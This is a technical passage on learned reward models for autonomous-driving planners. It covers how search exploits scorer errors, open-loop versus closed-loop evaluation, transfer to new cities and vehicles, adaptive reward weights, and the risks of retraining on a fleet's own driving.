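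The planner can do much worse if the scorer makes larger errors on unusual trajectories. Suppose the scorer is exact for a human-like trajectory worth 8 points, but its typical error is 3 points for unusual trajectories that are worth only 3. Each unusual trajectory then has about a 5% chance of scoring above 8. If the planner considers 100 of them and the errors are independent, at least one will score above 8 about 99% of the time, and the planner will then drive a bad trajectory. The scorer could still look excellent on a test set with hardly any unusual trajectories.

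The best evidence from driving is in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026). The method samples 64 sequences of acceleration and turning, keeps the eight that score best, and samples again around those. Scorers trained on a fixed list of trajectories were accurate on that list but much less accurate on other trajectories, and searching with them gave worse driving scores than not searching.

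The search worked with a scorer trained on freely generated trajectories and a penalty for moving far from the planner's original choice. On the harder NAVSIM test, the weakest planner's total score rose from 34.7 to 49.8 and the strongest planner's from 54.6 to 56.3. But one planner's lane-keeping score in the first stage of the test fell from 94.9 to 89.1, even though its total rose from 45.4 to 51.7.

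Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveTTO*, enlarged the set of candidate trajectories for six planners. The best candidate improved, but the one that a single learned scorer picked got worse. They also found scenes where moving the requested end of a trajectory sideways by 5 centimetres changed the true score from 100 to 0, an abrupt change that a smooth learned score can easily miss. Their remedy is to replace a trajectory only if two separately trained scorers both predict an improvement. This raised the score above zero in about half of the scenes where the original plan scored zero, but it also caused some new failures, so the overall share of zeros fell only from 1.63% to 1.13%. Two scorers trained on similar data may also share their errors.

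Chen and colleagues' reward model raised a planner's score only from 90.3 to 90.5, even with just four candidates to choose from. A perfect choice among them would have raised it to 93.0. With the reward model's choices, progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the collision-avoidance score fell from 98.4 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision score fell from 95.2 to 94.1.

All these scorers had learned to predict rule-based scores, so researchers could measure their errors exactly. For rewards learned from people's preferences, the clearest evidence comes from outside driving. On simulated robots, Tien and colleagues found that policies trained on such rewards could perform poorly even when the rewards predicted held-out choices well. The same probably happens in driving, but the size of the effect there is uncertain.

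Optimisation can also expose a bad trade-off in a reward with no prediction error, where more training data would not help. In *RefineDrive* (2026), training directly on the NAVSIM score raised progress from 82.0 to 87.2 but lowered the collision-avoidance score from 98.7 to 98.2. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) gave progress more weight, and the policy became so aggressive that its overall score fell below its starting point.

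Knox and colleagues recommend a test for when a planner finds a high-scoring trajectory that looks bad. Engineers change the trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour and score it again. If the original scores higher, the reward has a loophole. If the corrected version scores higher, the planner failed to find it.

Engineers can also run the search with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and simulate the winner each time. If larger searches find winners with higher learned rewards but more simulated collisions, the planner should search less widely or stay closer to human driving. Engineers can also add the bad winners to the training data with correct labels and retrain the reward. They should then repeat the search, because the new reward will have different errors.

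### A wrong reward or a failing policy

When a car drives badly in a new place, the reward may be wrong there, or something else may have failed.

| What changes | How the reward could be wrong | How the policy could fail under a good reward |
|---|---|---|
| City | It penalises leaving the lane centre, but narrow streets require it | It has never met this type of junction |
| Country | Local law or custom requires different behaviour | It can't read the signs |
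| Weather | Its following gap assumes dry brakes and tyres | The cameras see less |
| Traffic density | Its penalty on short gaps makes merging impossible | It predicts other drivers poorly |
| Vehicle | Passengers feel the same jerk differently | The cameras sit at a different height |

To tell these apart, engineers need the trajectory the car drove and a better one that local drivers or raters would choose. They should score both trajectories twice, first with the correct positions of everything in the scene and then with the positions the car's sensors reported. If the worse trajectory scores higher with the correct positions, the reward is wrong. If it scores higher only with the sensor positions, the error is in perception. If the better trajectory scores higher both times, the planner either never generated it or failed to follow it.

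One scene is not enough to judge a reward, so engineers should collect a few hundred pairs in each place. Suppose the reward agrees with local raters on 85% of 200 pairs at home and 70% of 200 pairs in a new city. The drop of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing on a random tenth of the home data would not have revealed this drop.

Sensor problems can look like planning problems. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, moved a published planner to a new vehicle in a new city. When they altered the images to look as if they came from the training camera, the planning score rose from 0.623 to 0.691 without any change to the planner. Similar corrections raised a separate vehicle detector's accuracy on a five-camera car from 0.041 to 0.420, also without retraining.

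In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a failure in the policy itself when they tested whether driving models could complete ordinary turns in three simulators built from real recordings. Turning the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made several models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise completed. For 71 failed turns, the researchers then rotated each planned path to correct the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns without any change to a reward, whereas rotating the path by the same angle in a random direction rescued only three.

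### How well rewards and policies transfer

Chen and colleagues also tested a learned reward outside its training data. They learned the reward from recordings of real roads, then used it to train a policy in the CARLA simulator.

| Training in CARLA | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| RL with the learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
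| RL with the rule-based reward | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |

The learned reward achieved about three quarters of the rule-based reward's gain in driving score, which is a good result for a model that had never trained on CARLA. Comfort fell sharply with both rewards, so poor transfer doesn't explain that loss. But the model only had to predict the same rule-based score in a new setting, so the experiment doesn't test whether people in different places want the same kind of driving.

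Policies seem to transfer less well. For five models in the study by Gao and colleagues, the developers had trained the model or reported its results in one of the three simulators. On average, these models completed 64% of turns in that simulator but only 36% in the other two. Some transfer is possible, though. When the researchers retrained 5% of a lane-keeping model's parameters in one simulator, its success rate rose from 19% to 76% there, and from 11% to 56% and 3% to 47% in the other two.

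### Rewards that adapt to the situation

A network can predict new reward weights as the scene changes, instead of using the same weights on every road. In *Driving Style Encoder*, Rosbach and colleagues at Volkswagen trained such a network on drives through central Hamburg. In every planning cycle, it receives 15 features and the steering and acceleration of each candidate trajectory, and predicts the 15 weights for the next cycle. The planner averages the weights over several cycles so that the car's driving style doesn't change abruptly.

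Training the adaptive reward reduced the expected distance from human driving by 78%, compared with 74% for a method that sorts situations into clusters and 60% for a single set of weights. These percentages are not fully comparable because the methods started from different distances. In test sections with sharp curves, and with stops and turns at traffic lights, the adaptive reward's average distance was 21% lower than the clustering method's. In plain lane following, it did worse than both simpler methods.

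The test sections were on the same route as the training sections, and the researchers turned off prediction of other road users' intentions. So the results show adaptation to different road types within one city, but not to a new city or to traffic.

Adaptive weights also complicate the acceptance tests, because each set of weights has its own indifference point. That point could be one crash per million kilometres on a straight road and one per thousand in a curve. Engineers should calculate the indifference point across all the weights the network produces, and should not let the network set the crash penalty. The weights also lag slightly behind changes in the scene, which could matter when a car turns from a main road into a school street.

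### Open-loop and closed-loop results

A reward that passes these tests on recorded scenes can still train a car that drives badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop tests use situations that a human driver reached, often penalise reasonable alternatives, and usually leave out other drivers' reactions. It also notes that closed-loop results depend on the controller and the simulator. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a plan can score well even when its intermediate points are hard for the controller to follow.

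Zhu and colleagues found the cause of one such failure. After moving the planner to the new vehicle, they trained it further on local human driving and then with several rewards. They tested it on 90 four-second events and chose half of these because the original planner had failed on them in open loop.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
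| Imitation of local drivers | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then RL on the planned trajectory's score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then RL on the driven path's score | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a term for human-like speed changes | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The planner with the best open-loop score had the most collisions. Its plans started about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was moving. The car follows only the first half-second of each plan before replanning, so it kept speeding up. Without correction, seven replans would add almost 5 m/s. The open-loop score barely reflects this error, since making the start of a recorded human trajectory 1 m/s faster changed the score by less than 0.001 on average.

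The large improvement came from applying the same scoring rules to the path the car drove instead of the trajectory it planned. An engineer who saw only the collisions might have rewritten a reward whose terms were adequate. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM, training on the planned trajectory's score slightly improved closed-loop success, from 88.3% to 89.6%, so the reversal doesn't always happen.

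However, the gap between NAVSIM and closed-loop results is often large. The models that Gao and colleagues tested in both settings completed 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM under a strict rule, but 9% to 68% in closed loop under a more lenient one. Recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the closed-loop turns.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust open-loop scores. Xu and colleagues write that NAVSIM scores correlate strongly with closed-loop results. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), training on open-loop driving skills raised a model's closed-loop score from 0.902 to 8.021. Both findings are compatible with the failure Zhu and colleagues found, since a score can be a fair guide to planners in general but become unreliable when a planner is trained to maximise it. Yang and colleagues treat open-loop scores as supporting evidence only, which seems right.

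Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. In one of the simulators Gao and colleagues used, the recorded human drive scored 0.88 without added vehicles and 0.15 with them, because a recording can't react to them. Two models had the same overall score of 0.46, but one completed 51% of the turns and the other 68%.

Full closed-loop training is also slow when a simulator has to generate new camera images. Zhu and colleagues kept the recorded images and updated only the car's own position and speed, which cut the time per simulated drive from 17 seconds to 0.9. The resulting planner did about as well. This method works only for a few seconds of driving, before the car has moved far from where the images were recorded.

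### When to refit

Takeovers, near misses, rule violations and collisions can all reveal a bad reward, but not every such event justifies a refit. For example, a passenger might take over only because they are late. For each event, engineers can score what the car did and what it should have done, using the same comparison as in a new city. They should refit the reward only if it scores the car's choice higher when computed from correct positions.

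Collisions and takeovers need to be considered together. Knox and colleagues point out that a safety driver who takes over early reduces the distance per takeover but increases the distance per collision. A fleet whose safety drivers take over early may therefore have very few collisions even if its planner is poor.

Engineers also need a threshold for acting on a change in the event rate. If a fleet normally has five near misses per 10,000 km and has 12 in the next 10,000 km, the probability of 12 or more if the underlying rate had not changed is about 0.5%. That justifies an investigation even if none of the 12 caused harm.

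Some changes, such as a new city, a new law, different tyres or a repositioned camera, call for new tests before anything goes wrong. A perception update can matter as much. If the new software measures every gap as half a metre shorter, the value of the following-gap feature changes in every scene even though its weight stays the same.

### Retraining on the car's own driving

The easiest data to collect is the fleet's own driving, but using it as an example of good driving can reinforce the reward's errors. Take again the car behind a slower one, where 80% of people follow closely and the fitted weight on the gap is 0.61. The planner itself follows closely every time, so if its drives make up part of the training data, the next fit changes as follows:

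| Share of recordings from the fleet | Share that follow closely | Fitted weight on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 84% | 0.34 |
| 50% | 90% | −0.20 |

When half the recordings come from the fleet, the learned reward encourages the car to leave too short a gap, even though human drivers have not changed how they drive.

Takeovers can hide the resulting danger. Suppose one in 1,000 close approaches would end in a crash, but the safety driver always brakes in time to prevent it. The log then contains many short gaps and no crashes, so a model that learns risk from the log will assign short gaps no crash risk. Engineers should label those takeovers as failures, or simulate what would have happened without them.

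A planner can still learn the consequences of actions from the fleet's driving. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation. Its planner predicts the consequences of possible actions, then favours those with high predicted reward and low collision risk. Such a planner tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates, and recordings of competent driving contain few of the failures that could correct these overestimates. Qu and colleagues therefore first train the planner on failures that weaker simulated drivers cause, with an expert's action and valuation recorded at every step.

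As the planner drives, its predictions of reward and collision risk are updated from measured outcomes. The parts that learned from the expert's judgement stay fixed, because data from the planner's own driving contains no such judgement. Every update also includes some of the original data, and the planner scores its options with slowly changing copies of the updated parts. Updating the predictions of reward, risk and how the scene would change made every type of collision less common.

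Even with these safeguards, engineers should keep a separate set of human drives and staged failures that no refit uses, and test each new reward on it before release. They should add new cases as the fleet encounters them but never remove the old ones, since a refit that fixes merging in one city may bring back tailgating in another.
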